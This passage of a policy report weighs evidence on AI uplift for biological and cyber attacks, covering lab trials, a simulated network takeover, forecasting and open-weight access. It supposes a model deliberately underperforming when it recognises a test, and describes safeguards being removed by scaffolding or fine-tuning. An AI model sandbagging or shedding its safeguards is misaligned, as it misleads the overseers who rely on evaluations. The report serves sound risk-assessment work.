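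Whether the virology rule sketched earlier, with its ten-point trigger, would have applied depends on the outcome it uses. The group with models did about five points better on average across the five tasks, which is too small a gap to trigger the rule. A rule based only on cell growing would have applied, because the gap there was 13.6 points, although that gap could be due to chance. The group with models did slightly worse on the core tasks together. A regulator that chose the outcome after seeing these results could justify either decision, so it has to name the outcome before the trial starts.

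### Why high scores and modest uplift can both be true

In the Virology Capabilities Test's questions, an expert has already noticed the problem, described it in technical language and supplied the relevant image. A beginner in a lab has to do all this alone. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image. Beginners may also fail to recognise a wrong answer, which Hong and colleagues suggest is one reason models seem to help trained researchers more. People who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

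Text is also a poor way to teach some skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Biologists call skills that are hard to put into words tacit knowledge, and the trial's result at first looked like evidence that a lack of it was the main barrier.

In November 2026, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), complicated that reading. It examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which they could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested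 several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

That raises the apparent success rate for the hands-on stage from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The language models contributed to the wrong choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 made several serious mistakes that 2026 models don't make, and handled badly written questions less well.

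A rough calculation shows how much difference better advice might make. Of the 77 people in the group with models, 60 requested materials. If all 60 had made the right choices and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the group, would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the web-only group. The estimate is generous, because people who spotted the right pieces in 2025 may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. But it shows that newer models could produce a clear uplift even if people's laboratory skills didn't improve.

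Trials on computer-based tasks have found a larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times its original level, while the headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. The benefit varied even among these computer-based tasks. The largest gain was in designing DNA fragments, where the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. On a long-form virology test, beginners with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

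Earlier trials asked people to answer questions about a biological attack or to plan one on paper. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 participants that found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4, and a RAND exercise in which language models made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. They warn against comparing the size of uplift across such different studies. Averaging a fourfold gain on computer tasks with a 1.4-fold gain in a laboratory would not give a meaningful estimate of either, because the two results measure different things.

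Researchers still dispute how much of the remaining barrier is tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use the term for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that beginners can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, while diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience. The Active Site results partly support them, because more than half of the web-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks. But more than nine in ten participants did not complete the core tasks, with or without a model. Jia and colleagues believe the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. If they are right, inexperience protects society less than the trial's low completion rates suggest.

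The trial is also weak evidence about anyone other than beginners. A trained biologist can ask more precise questions and discard bad answers. Chan and colleagues expect already capable state programmes to gain relatively less, but note that a small improvement could matter more for a well-equipped team. METR considers trials of expert teams essential, although experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. Until someone runs those trials, the Active Site result can support leaving beginners' access to mid-2025 models unchanged, but not a similar decision about experts or 2026 models.

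### A simulated company network

For cyberattacks, the most cited realistic task test comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Its cyber range is a practice network that simulates a company's computer systems. To take over the network, an AI agent has to complete 32 steps without human help. None of the models the institute tested up to February 2026 completed all 32. The successes already mentioned, two in ten for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for Mythos Preview, came after that. The developers of both models have since released stronger ones.

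Steady progress can take a model from never finishing the chain to sometimes finishing it, a change that looks like a sudden leap. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that a failure at any step ends the attempt. A model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes the whole chain in 0.9^32 of its attempts, or about 3%. At 95% per step it finishes 19% of the time, and at 98% it finishes 52%. In a real network some steps are much harder than others, and an agent can often go back and try again. But the calculation shows why testers should also report how many steps a model completes on average. That figure would rise well before the first full success and give a regulator some warning. The 22 small steps in the Active Site trial similarly revealed progress that the completion rates did not show.

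### What ten attempts can establish

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a single completed attack on this network as the trigger, but whether a model reaches that threshold depends partly on luck. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of failing ten in a row, so a test of ten attempts would miss it more often than not.

| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 50 attempts | In 100 attempts |
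|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Testers would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from the model with the 5% success rate, and 299 attempts for a model with a 1% rate.

Ten attempts also give only a rough idea of how capable a model is. Using a standard 95% interval, two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally good at the task, eight successes in their 20 combined attempts would be split at least as unevenly as two and six about 17% of the time. The results are therefore strong evidence that both models can complete the attack, but only weak evidence that one is better at it.

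These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. If a model tends to repeat the same mistake, ten attempts provide less information than ten independent ones would. The attempts also all take place on one network, so they provide little evidence of how the success rate would vary between companies.

A regulator has to decide which kind of mistake it would rather make. Suppose it wants to restrict models whose true success rate is above 5%. People who want demonstrated risk might prefer that it act only when the results rule out a rate of 5% or lower. Three successes in ten attempts would be enough to restrict a model under this rule, but two would not. The regulator could instead restrict a model unless the results rule out a rate above 5%, which suits those who favour precaution. The developer would then need 59 failures in a row to avoid the restriction. The two rules lead to opposite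 decisions for any model with zero, one or two successes in ten attempts, although both use the same 5% limit and the same test.

Another reason the rule must specify the number of attempts is that a developer could otherwise improve its chance of avoiding a first-success trigger by testing less. If a model has a 5% success rate, a developer that tests it ten times has a 60% chance of avoiding the trigger, compared with 21% for a developer that tests it 30 times.

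### Why the computing budget must be fixed

An AI agent uses computing power with every command it considers, so a small computing budget may force it to stop after its first idea fails. A larger budget lets it try other routes and correct its errors. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack by any one route, and that the routes are independent. With enough computing power to try 20 routes instead of one, the same model's chance of success rises from 5% to 64%. The
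claim that it "can complete the attack" is therefore unclear unless the budget is stated.

If testers spend more on each new model than on the last, they will see progress even if the models have not improved. If a developer spends less than a serious attacker would, a test that finds no danger offers little reassurance. Fixing the budget solves the first problem but can worsen the second, because attackers can buy more attempts for the same money as computing gets cheaper. A regulator could use one budget that never changes, to compare models across years, and another that it reviews regularly and sets at what the attackers of concern could afford. The tools, the instructions and any hints given to the model also need to stay the same, since they can change the result.

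### What incidents add

An incident proves that a harm can happen, but it rarely shows how much AI contributed. To judge that, investigators need to know what the attacker asked a model to do, whether the answers were correct and whether the attack would have worked without them. The developer's logs can help, but only if the attacker used a hosted service.

Incidents are most useful for harms that are frequent and easy to recognise, such as the fake sexual images discussed earlier. For rare disasters, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, as it was for Challenger. Three years without a large biological attack would rule out only an average rate above one a year, with 95% confidence.

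### Errors in both directions

Several common problems make a model look safer in tests than it is. Testers may not draw out its full abilities. Chan and colleagues note that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make it more capable, and can even get it to give help that it would refuse to give without the software. METR adds that outsiders may take months after a release to build such software, and that many trial participants are slow to learn how to use AI well. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their own result as a worst-case estimate.

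A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do worse. If a model that can succeed 20% of the time recognised half of its attempts as tests and failed those on purpose, its measured success rate would fall to 10%, and the chance of seeing no success in ten attempts would rise from 11% to 35%. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning and make the tasks harder to distinguish from real work, but a low score from a model that might be holding back is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

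Other problems make a model look more dangerous than it is. The institute's simulated network has no defenders to detect and shut out intruders. Suppose defenders had a 3% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The attack would get past them 38% of the time, so a success rate of 60% on the undefended network would fall to about 23%. With a 10% chance at each step, it would fall to 2%. Even modest defences could therefore greatly reduce the attack's chance of success, although many schools and small firms have nobody watching for intruders. Participants in the Active Site trial similarly did not have to set up a laboratory or buy supplies, and the trial treated the stages of the work as separate tasks.

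Knowing the direction of these errors helps in interpreting a result, even though the errors don't cancel out. A model's failure is reassuring when the test was easy, with a large budget, skilled testers and no defenders, while its success is most worrying when the test was hard. A success on an undefended network is a reason for safeguards and further testing, but a regulator can't estimate expected harm from it alone, because that requires knowing how often real attacks would succeed.

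The hardest problem with human trials is that they take so long. Four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and its results appeared about six months after it ended. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR says is comparable to major biology benchmarks, and took a team of four more than a year. METR thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. It proposes running quick benchmarks on each new model and using trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmark results still mean what people think they mean.

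Under that plan, a company could release a hosted model after the quick tests and tighten its safeguards if the next trial found a large uplift. METR recommends building those safeguards in advance, because they take months to develop. It also says the plan assumes that society can tolerate the risk for a few months and that the company can partly reverse the release, which rules out releasing open weights.

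## Whether forecasts and risk models are good enough to act on

METR's plan works only if society can tolerate the added risk for a few months. A laboratory trial cannot measure that risk, because it also depends on how many people would try to start an epidemic and how many would die if one succeeded. Researchers therefore ask experts for probabilities, or build models that combine many smaller estimates. Either method gives a government a figure to weigh against the drawbacks of a restriction, but few real events exist to check it against.

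### What experts expect AI to add

The largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for it, along with 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

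Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what language models could do by early 2026, and under assumptions about protective measures.

| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
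| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Some other capabilities raised the median by about as much as the virology test did, and the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'. Superforecasters and experts do not always agree, however. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which they gave similar probabilities for a catastrophic natural pandemic (medians of 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for experts). The superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities for other biological risks, in some cases around 100 times lower.

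The 0.4% figure assumes that developers keep the weights of the most advanced models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, and that major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds in the influenza scenario, but the figure does not show what safeguards on models would achieve alone. Screening would also stop some attackers who never used AI. If it lowered the risk without AI from 0.3% to 0.2%, for example, AI would still account for half of the remaining 0.4%.

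Most participants thought AI would meet the virology condition after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had met it by April 2025, matching the top team in a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with SecureBio. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another condition, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The Active Site trial gives no sign that models from mid-2025 met the influenza condition.

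The 1.5% forecast is not a reliable estimate of the current risk. The experts were imagining that AI had passed the test years earlier than they expected, and they may have assumed that such an AI would be much more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be. After o3 passed the test, the institute put a very similar question to another panel, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The panels had different members, so this does not prove that anyone changed their mind, but it does suggest that a conditional forecast like this one can go out of date as soon as people see what passing the test involves.

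### A model of the lone attacker

A panel's median comes without an argument that critics can take apart. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, supplies one for part of the risk, attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with the relevant background and resources
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
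- the share of those who could get materials and avoid being stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack starts an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates the number of people from census and education data, and relies more on judgement for the other quantities. In his main scenario, AI allows an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps attackers write a workable plan. With no new protective measures, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each.

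Multiplying his central values by hand shows where the increase comes from. Without AI, about 70% of the risk comes from the roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology. With AI, about 60% comes from the 20 million people with science and engineering degrees, who are individually less skilled. In this model, restricting help for beginners would therefore address most of the added risk, even if trained biologists kept full access.

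Righetti assumes that people without doctorates would be twice as likely to attempt an attack if they knew that AI could help them succeed. Almost half of the increase in risk he calculates depends on this assumption, which no laboratory trial could test. He lists the rate at which people turn to such violence among the quantities with the weakest evidence.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own values. Their medians were a little lower than Righetti's, with the probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning and may have stayed close to his figures. Even so, some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. The typical range also widened with each step towards harm, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a factor of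 100 for the probability of an epidemic and a factor of 1,000 for deaths.

### From a forecast to a decision

The rise in the 2025 survey from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points. Multiplied by at least 100,000 deaths, it gives at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Whether that justifies a restriction depends on how much of the added risk the restriction would remove and what it would cost:

> Net value = added probability × deaths per epidemic × share of risk removed × value per death avoided − cost

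The table below uses $8 million per death and three estimates of the added risk. The lowest is the 0.4-point rise that a later panel expected if a trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed at laboratory work. The highest combines the 1.2-point rise with Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic.

| Added probability and deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths added a year | Value of removing 10% of the added risk | Value of removing 50% | Value of removing 90% |
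|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points, 100,000 deaths | 400 | $0.3 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 1.2 points, 100,000 deaths | 1,200 | $1 billion | $4.8 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 1.2 points, 2.5 million deaths | 30,000 | $24 billion | $120 billion | $216 billion |

Suppose a restriction costs $2 billion a year in lost research and business. On the lowest estimate, it is worth imposing if it removes 90% of the added risk but not if it removes half. On the middle estimate, removing half is enough. On the highest, removing only a tenth is worth twelve times the restriction's cost.

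A government usually has more than one restriction to choose from. In a hypothetical case, classifiers on dangerous biology requests cost $0.5 billion a year and remove 40% of the added risk, while a complete ban on AI help with virology costs $6 billion a year and removes 50%. The classifiers save more than they cost on all three estimates. The ban costs more than it saves on the lower two, but on the highest its net benefit is about $18 billion a year greater than that of the classifiers.

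The officials in this example could adopt the classifiers without settling which forecast is right. They would need a better forecast only to decide on the ban, which would cost an extra $5.5 billion and remove another 10% of the added risk. The ban would be worthwhile only if AI adds more than about 6,900 expected deaths a year, a figure well above the middle estimate but well below the highest.

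The costs of the ban in such a calculation can include deaths. If the ban delayed a treatment that would have saved 1,000 people a year, that loss would be valued at $8 billion at the same rate, and the ban would be a bad choice on the middle estimate even if it had no other costs.

### Why a median is not an expected value

The median is a sensible summary of a panel's forecasts because a few extreme answers barely move it. But calculating expected harm requires the average, which can be far above the median when a few panelists think a risk is high.

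In the later panel, a quarter of the 77 forecasters put the annual risk of an outbreak below 0.005% and a quarter put it above 1%. The median of 0.3% doesn't depend on how far above 1% the top quarter's answers were, but the average does. If those answers had all been exactly 1%, the overall average would have been at least 0.33%, and if they had averaged 5%, it would have been at least 1.3%.

An official who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the average. But a few alarmed forecasters can then determine the policy, and one careless answer of 50% can outweigh dozens of careful ones. The median avoids this, but it is the same whether the most worried quarter of forecasters said 2% or 20%.

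Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. Suppose three experts raise their estimates from 0.1% to 1.5%, from 0.3% to 0.4% and from 1% to 1.6%. The panel's median goes from 0.3% to 1.5%, a rise of 1.2 points, but the median of the experts' individual rises is only 0.6 points. A similar problem appears in the estimates of the six experts who reviewed Righetti's model. Their median probability of an epidemic tripled in the AI scenario, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while their median for annual deaths rose by only 40%, from 5,000 to 7,000. If one person held both views, they would imply that each epidemic is less deadly in the AI scenario, but nothing in the scenario would make it so.

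Righetti's own death figures are also medians from a computer simulation. In the AI scenario, the 90% range is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and the high values pull the average far above the median of 14,000. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the long-tailed shape he assumes for many of his inputs, the average is about four times the median, and AI would add around 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. In the example of the ban and the classifiers, that change alone would make the ban a much stronger option.

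A government can avoid much of this trouble by running the calculation separately for each forecaster. It could then report, for instance, that 60 of 68 participants' estimates favour the classifiers and 15 favour the ban. These counts also show officials how many forecasters they would have to disbelieve to choose differently.

### Testing the forecasters on a laboratory trial

Nobody can wait for epidemics to find out which forecasters are right, but forecasts about the Active Site trial could be checked against its results. Before those results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of beginners would complete all three core laboratory tasks.

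| | Web only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group overestimated how well beginners would do, and the virologists were furthest off. The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Their advantage is also less clear on how much the models would help, which matters most for a restriction. Superforecasters expected the models to double the success rate and virologists expected them to raise it by a third, but the trial found no increase.

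Accuracy on the trial did not show whose epidemic forecasts were right. The survey also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 15 people whose trial forecasts were best, the median was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full panel. But the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a seventyfold difference. People who agree about how beginners perform in a laboratory can still disagree about how many people would attempt an attack and what would happen next.

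Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The change was small given how wrong they had been about the trial, but it may be reasonable, because the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether AI helps beginners. The trial also tested only some of the steps needed for a deliberate attack.

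The forecasters did treat the trial as relevant. They said that if a repeat found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, their median probability for the outbreak would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Such forecasts help a government decide in advance how much weight to give a trial result. A fivefold uplift would add about 0.4 percentage points, or at least 400 expected deaths a year. That increase justifies a modest safeguard more easily than a broad ban.

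The range of answers was much narrower in the second survey. The trial may have resolved some disagreements, but the participants had also seen one another's forecasts, and people can move towards a group's view without becoming more accurate.

The two studies found errors in opposite directions. Most people in the 2025 survey expected AI to take years longer to match the virologists than it did, while most people in the follow-up expected it to help beginners more than it did. Officials therefore cannot correct expert forecasts by assuming that experts consistently worry too much or too little. The next trial could show which error matters more. After learning the results, the panel expected 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Those forecasts look low if newer models avoid the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the chat transcripts.

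### Nine models of cyberattacks

Cybercrime leaves far more records than biological terrorism, so cyber models start from better data. Murray and colleagues found added risk in seven of the nine kinds of attack they studied, and estimated that the risk would be much higher still if AI could reliably complete every task in the two benchmarks they used.

None of the four main quantities (the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage) explained most of the increase. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. Of the fourteen types of activity in the models, it helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code and causing damage. But the help varied a lot within each of these three, so a rule targeting one of them might achieve much less against some attacks than others.

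The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and their comparison of human and simulated experts shows one reason why. The nine cybersecurity specialists who assessed one of the attacks disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more when they considered AI systems that could do harder tasks. Language models playing the role of experts gave probabilities similar to the specialists', but they predicted smaller increases in the other quantities and showed less uncertainty.

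If the same pattern holds for the eight attacks that only simulated experts assessed, human specialists would have estimated larger increases and given wider ranges. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the simulated experts are built with the same kind of technology whose risks they estimate.

Despite these limits, a government can use a finding that AI adds risk in seven of nine kinds of attack to decide where to look first. But the risk models cannot support a rule that bans an AI model once its expected harm reaches $1 billion a year, because a change in one expert's view of the number of attackers could move the estimate across that threshold.

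### The case against using probabilities

In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. A probability can come from how often something has happened before, from a well-tested theory or from somebody's judgement. AI has never caused an extinction and no theory predicts when it would, so only judgement is left, and they say that nobody can measure how good a forecaster's judgement is about events this rare. They also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's hunch is not such a reason, even when expressed as a percentage.

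Ten years without a human-caused epidemic would be little help in telling whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of such a decade is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic for the record to be 20 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. Righetti describes a 2005 survey in which experts saw a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Whether or not an attack occurred, the outcome could not have shown that forecast to be wrong.

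Kapoor has also criticised the evidence behind biological forecasts. Peppin, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed research on two routes to harm: language models that provide information and plans, and specialised biological tools that help create new biological material. They judged the existing studies to be early-stage and often speculative. Researchers have since run better tests, including the Active Site trial. These improve estimates of what a beginner can do, but not of how many beginners would attempt an attack.

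Extinction is an extreme case, and the objection weakens as events become more common. Analysts can check a forecast of ransomware attacks within a year. Natural epidemics have killed more than 100,000 people, so there is some evidence about how epidemics of that size spread and how many people they kill, but hardly any about how often someone would start one on purpose.

Defenders of risk estimates reply that officials cannot avoid guessing. Suppose a government rejects a restriction that would cost $2 billion a year and remove half of the added risk. If it values preventing a death at $8 million, it is acting as if AI adds fewer than 500 expected deaths a year. That means an added annual probability below 0.5 percentage points for an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, or below 0.02 points for one that would kill 2.5 million. The government's decision makes sense only if the risk is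 that low, even if it refuses to write down an estimate. Murray and colleagues make the related argument that publishing uncertain estimates lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make the total reliable. A figure such as 1.5% can also give a guess more authority than it deserves, especially once people quote it without its conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The classifiers in the earlier example nearly meet this standard because they are worth their cost on all three estimates, although they would be a waste of money if AI added no risk. Officials can only find out whether a policy works across a range of estimates by testing it against several of them, so the two sides are closer in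 practice than their arguments suggest. They disagree most about expensive restrictions that are justified only if the high estimates are right.

### Rankings, bottlenecks and missing checks

A risk model can correctly show which measure to take first even if its estimate of total damage is wrong. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, note that two models may produce very different estimates of annual damage but the same ranking of measures. They think this shared ranking may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of either estimate.

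The example of the classifiers and the ban shows when such rankings stay correct despite errors in the risk estimate. The classifiers remove 80 percentage points of the added risk for every $1 billion spent, and the ban removes about eight. If analysts have overestimated the number of attackers tenfold, the benefits of both fall by the same proportion and the classifiers are still the better value. The error would affect the ranking only if it changed the share of the risk that each measure removes, for instance because most attackers turned out to be experts who could get around classifiers. Whether the ban is worth adding once the classifiers are in place depends on the total added risk, which the ranking does not show.

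In Righetti's model, people with ordinary science degrees account for much of the added risk, which is a good reason to study whether beginners can do the practical work. But he found that raising their laboratory success rate to 10% and changing nothing else would still leave median deaths below 10,000 a year. If one in a million of them were also willing to try each year, deaths would exceed 100,000. A policy based only on the laboratory bottleneck would miss much of that increase.

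Agreement between models is more convincing when they were built separately. For example, two models that both assume defenders will not adapt can agree and be wrong for the same reason. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different structures, as weather forecasters do, and examining the assumptions behind any disagreement. This work requires people who understand both AI and the field in question, and the workshop's participants thought such people were rare.

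The biggest weakness of AI risk models is their lack of validation. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Even in cybersecurity, reports of damage vary widely between sources and often do not record whether the attacker used AI. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, it will also become harder to measure what they could do without it.

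Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks in the meantime. Modellers can vary each input to see which ones change the result, and test individual parts of a model against evidence. Comparing experts' forecasts with the results of the Active Site trial was a check of this kind, and it showed that the experts had overestimated how well beginners would do in a laboratory. A model can pass every such check and still give the wrong total risk, because no one has tested the parts that describe attackers' intentions.

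Most risk models also cover only a few scenarios, so their totals tend to be too low. Righetti, for example, leaves out states, larger groups and toxins, and suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI with the same capabilities. If a partial total exceeds the harm a government will accept, and the estimates behind it are sound, the missing scenarios only strengthen the case for a restriction. But a partial total below that limit is weak evidence that an AI model is safe to release, because a scenario nobody has modelled could push the total above it. Jackson and colleagues therefore think incomplete risk models are better suited to choosing between protective measures than to certifying safety, which would need worst-case estimates.

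## Which access level the added risk belongs to

A government can use an incomplete risk model to choose between protective measures, and one of the main choices is how people may access an AI model. A capability too dangerous to publish as open weights may be safe enough on a hosted service. To judge this, officials need to know, for each access level, how easily people can get past the safeguards, how many would-be attackers would have access, and how quickly someone would notice and stop misuse.

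### How one capability produces different risks

Suppose a model can break into the websites of small firms, and 1,000 people want to use it for that. If the model is on a public hosted service, all of them can open an account. Filters stop 800 of them, and the company closes the other 200 accounts after an average of 25 days. If the weights are open, only 600 have the skill and hardware to run the model, but they can remove its safeguards and nobody can cut off their access. If the company gives access only to people it has vetted, five of the 1,000 get through, and they can use the model's full ability until the company catches them after 20 days.

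| Access level | Attackers who get in | Share who get the dangerous help | Days until stopped | Days of misuse a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | 5 | 100% | 20 | 100 |
| Public hosted access | 1,000 | 20% | 25 | 5,000 |
| Open weights | 600 | 100% | Never (365 a year) | 219,000 |

On these invented figures, open weights lead to 44 times as much misuse as the public service, mostly because nobody can stop the misuse. If the company never noticed misuse, the public service would produce 73,000 days of it, a third as many as open weights. If the filters also stopped no one, the service would produce 365,000 days, more than open weights. A hosted service is therefore safer only if its filters and monitoring work.

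Counting days suits cyberattacks, which usually take sustained use of a model. It suits biology less well, because someone who has laboratory instructions keeps them after the company closes the account. If one answer is enough, it is better to count the attackers who ever get it, which would be five with vetted access, 200 on the public service and 600 with open weights. The gap between public access and open weights then shrinks from 44-fold to threefold. Monitoring would still help against beginners who needed advice throughout the work, as the participants in the eight-week Active Site trial did. But the safety of a public service that offers help with biology depends more on blocking the first dangerous answer.

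### What open weights add

Much of the evidence against open weights concerns how easily people can remove safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* collects experiments from around 2023. In one, researchers undid a model's safety training with roughly a hundred examples. In another, a few harmful examples were enough, and even harmless training data weakened the safeguards. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own records could therefore make it less safe by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that standard tests often miss this kind of damage.

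Researchers have also removed a closed model's safeguards through its developer's customisation service. The developer can detect such an attempt and close the account, but nobody can do this for a downloaded model, and people may be running thousands of modified versions that no safety tester has seen. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). A test of the original model is therefore poor evidence about an open release. Testers need to try removing the safeguards before they measure what the model can do.

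Removing the safeguards adds little risk if the model has no dangerous ability, or if an equally capable model is already public. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they warned against treating this as proof of safety because the models were improving quickly. The case for restriction therefore relies on two findings, that the best closed models have a dangerous ability and that an open model with the same ability could not keep its safeguards.

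The AI Frontiers essay, a guest commentary in favour of openness, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only when the risk is unacceptable and less costly measures would not reduce it enough. It also mentions that open weights let auditors look for hidden faults. The essay objects to laws that exempt small models and impose uncertain liability on large ones. Under such laws, the developer of a large open model could be liable for changes it cannot prevent, while a closed developer can control how people use its model.

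The commentary accepts that hosted controls measurably reduce misuse, but defends openness partly on the grounds that the best models of the time gave attackers only negligible advantages. The Active Site trial from the same summer is consistent with that claim for beginners in biology. The claim is out of date for cyberattacks, because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview have since taken over a simulated company network without human help. That is a reason for caution about publishing the weights of models with this ability, but not about the many open models that lack it.

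The benefits of open weights are no better measured than the risks. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of advanced open models and turned to related research, such as a 2024 estimate that open-source software, most of which is not AI, contributes about 2.2% of national income in the long run. The number of modified models is also only a measure of activity, since many of them may have hardly any users.

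People on both sides could accept a requirement to test models before release. According to a Tech Policy Press essay on the US government's AI risk reviews, banning open models is a terrible idea, but there is no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk. The AI Frontiers commentary would accept outside testing of the most advanced models, if necessary, along with a written explanation of the decision to release. A testing requirement would produce the missing evidence while leaving most open models available.

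### How long a restriction stays useful

A limit on a closed model gives much less protection once an open model has the same ability. In a 2024 report that Özcan and colleagues cite, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected the gap to shrink quickly. Later releases from the Chinese company DeepSeek narrowed the gap, while Meta's Llama 4 did worse than expected. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan still estimated that open models were months behind.

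The Epoch AI range is too old to set an expiry date for a restriction today, but its width shows how much the length of the lag matters. Suppose a health service needs nine months to repair the flaws that a new model can find. If open models trail by 22 months, the service finishes 13 months before attackers have an equivalent tool. If they trail by five, attackers have one for four months before the repairs are done. If officials also take three months after the closed model's launch to impose the restriction, only two months of that five-month lag remain. Officials need a current estimate for the specific ability they are worried about, since an average over many tasks could be wrong for that ability by more than a year.

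Restricting access to a closed model can also lengthen the lag before open models match it. Some US officials allege that Chinese developers copy abilities from American closed models by training on their outputs, a practice known as adversarial distillation. The restriction will delay open models if distillation is a large part of how they catch up, but it will make little difference if their developers rely mostly on their own research.

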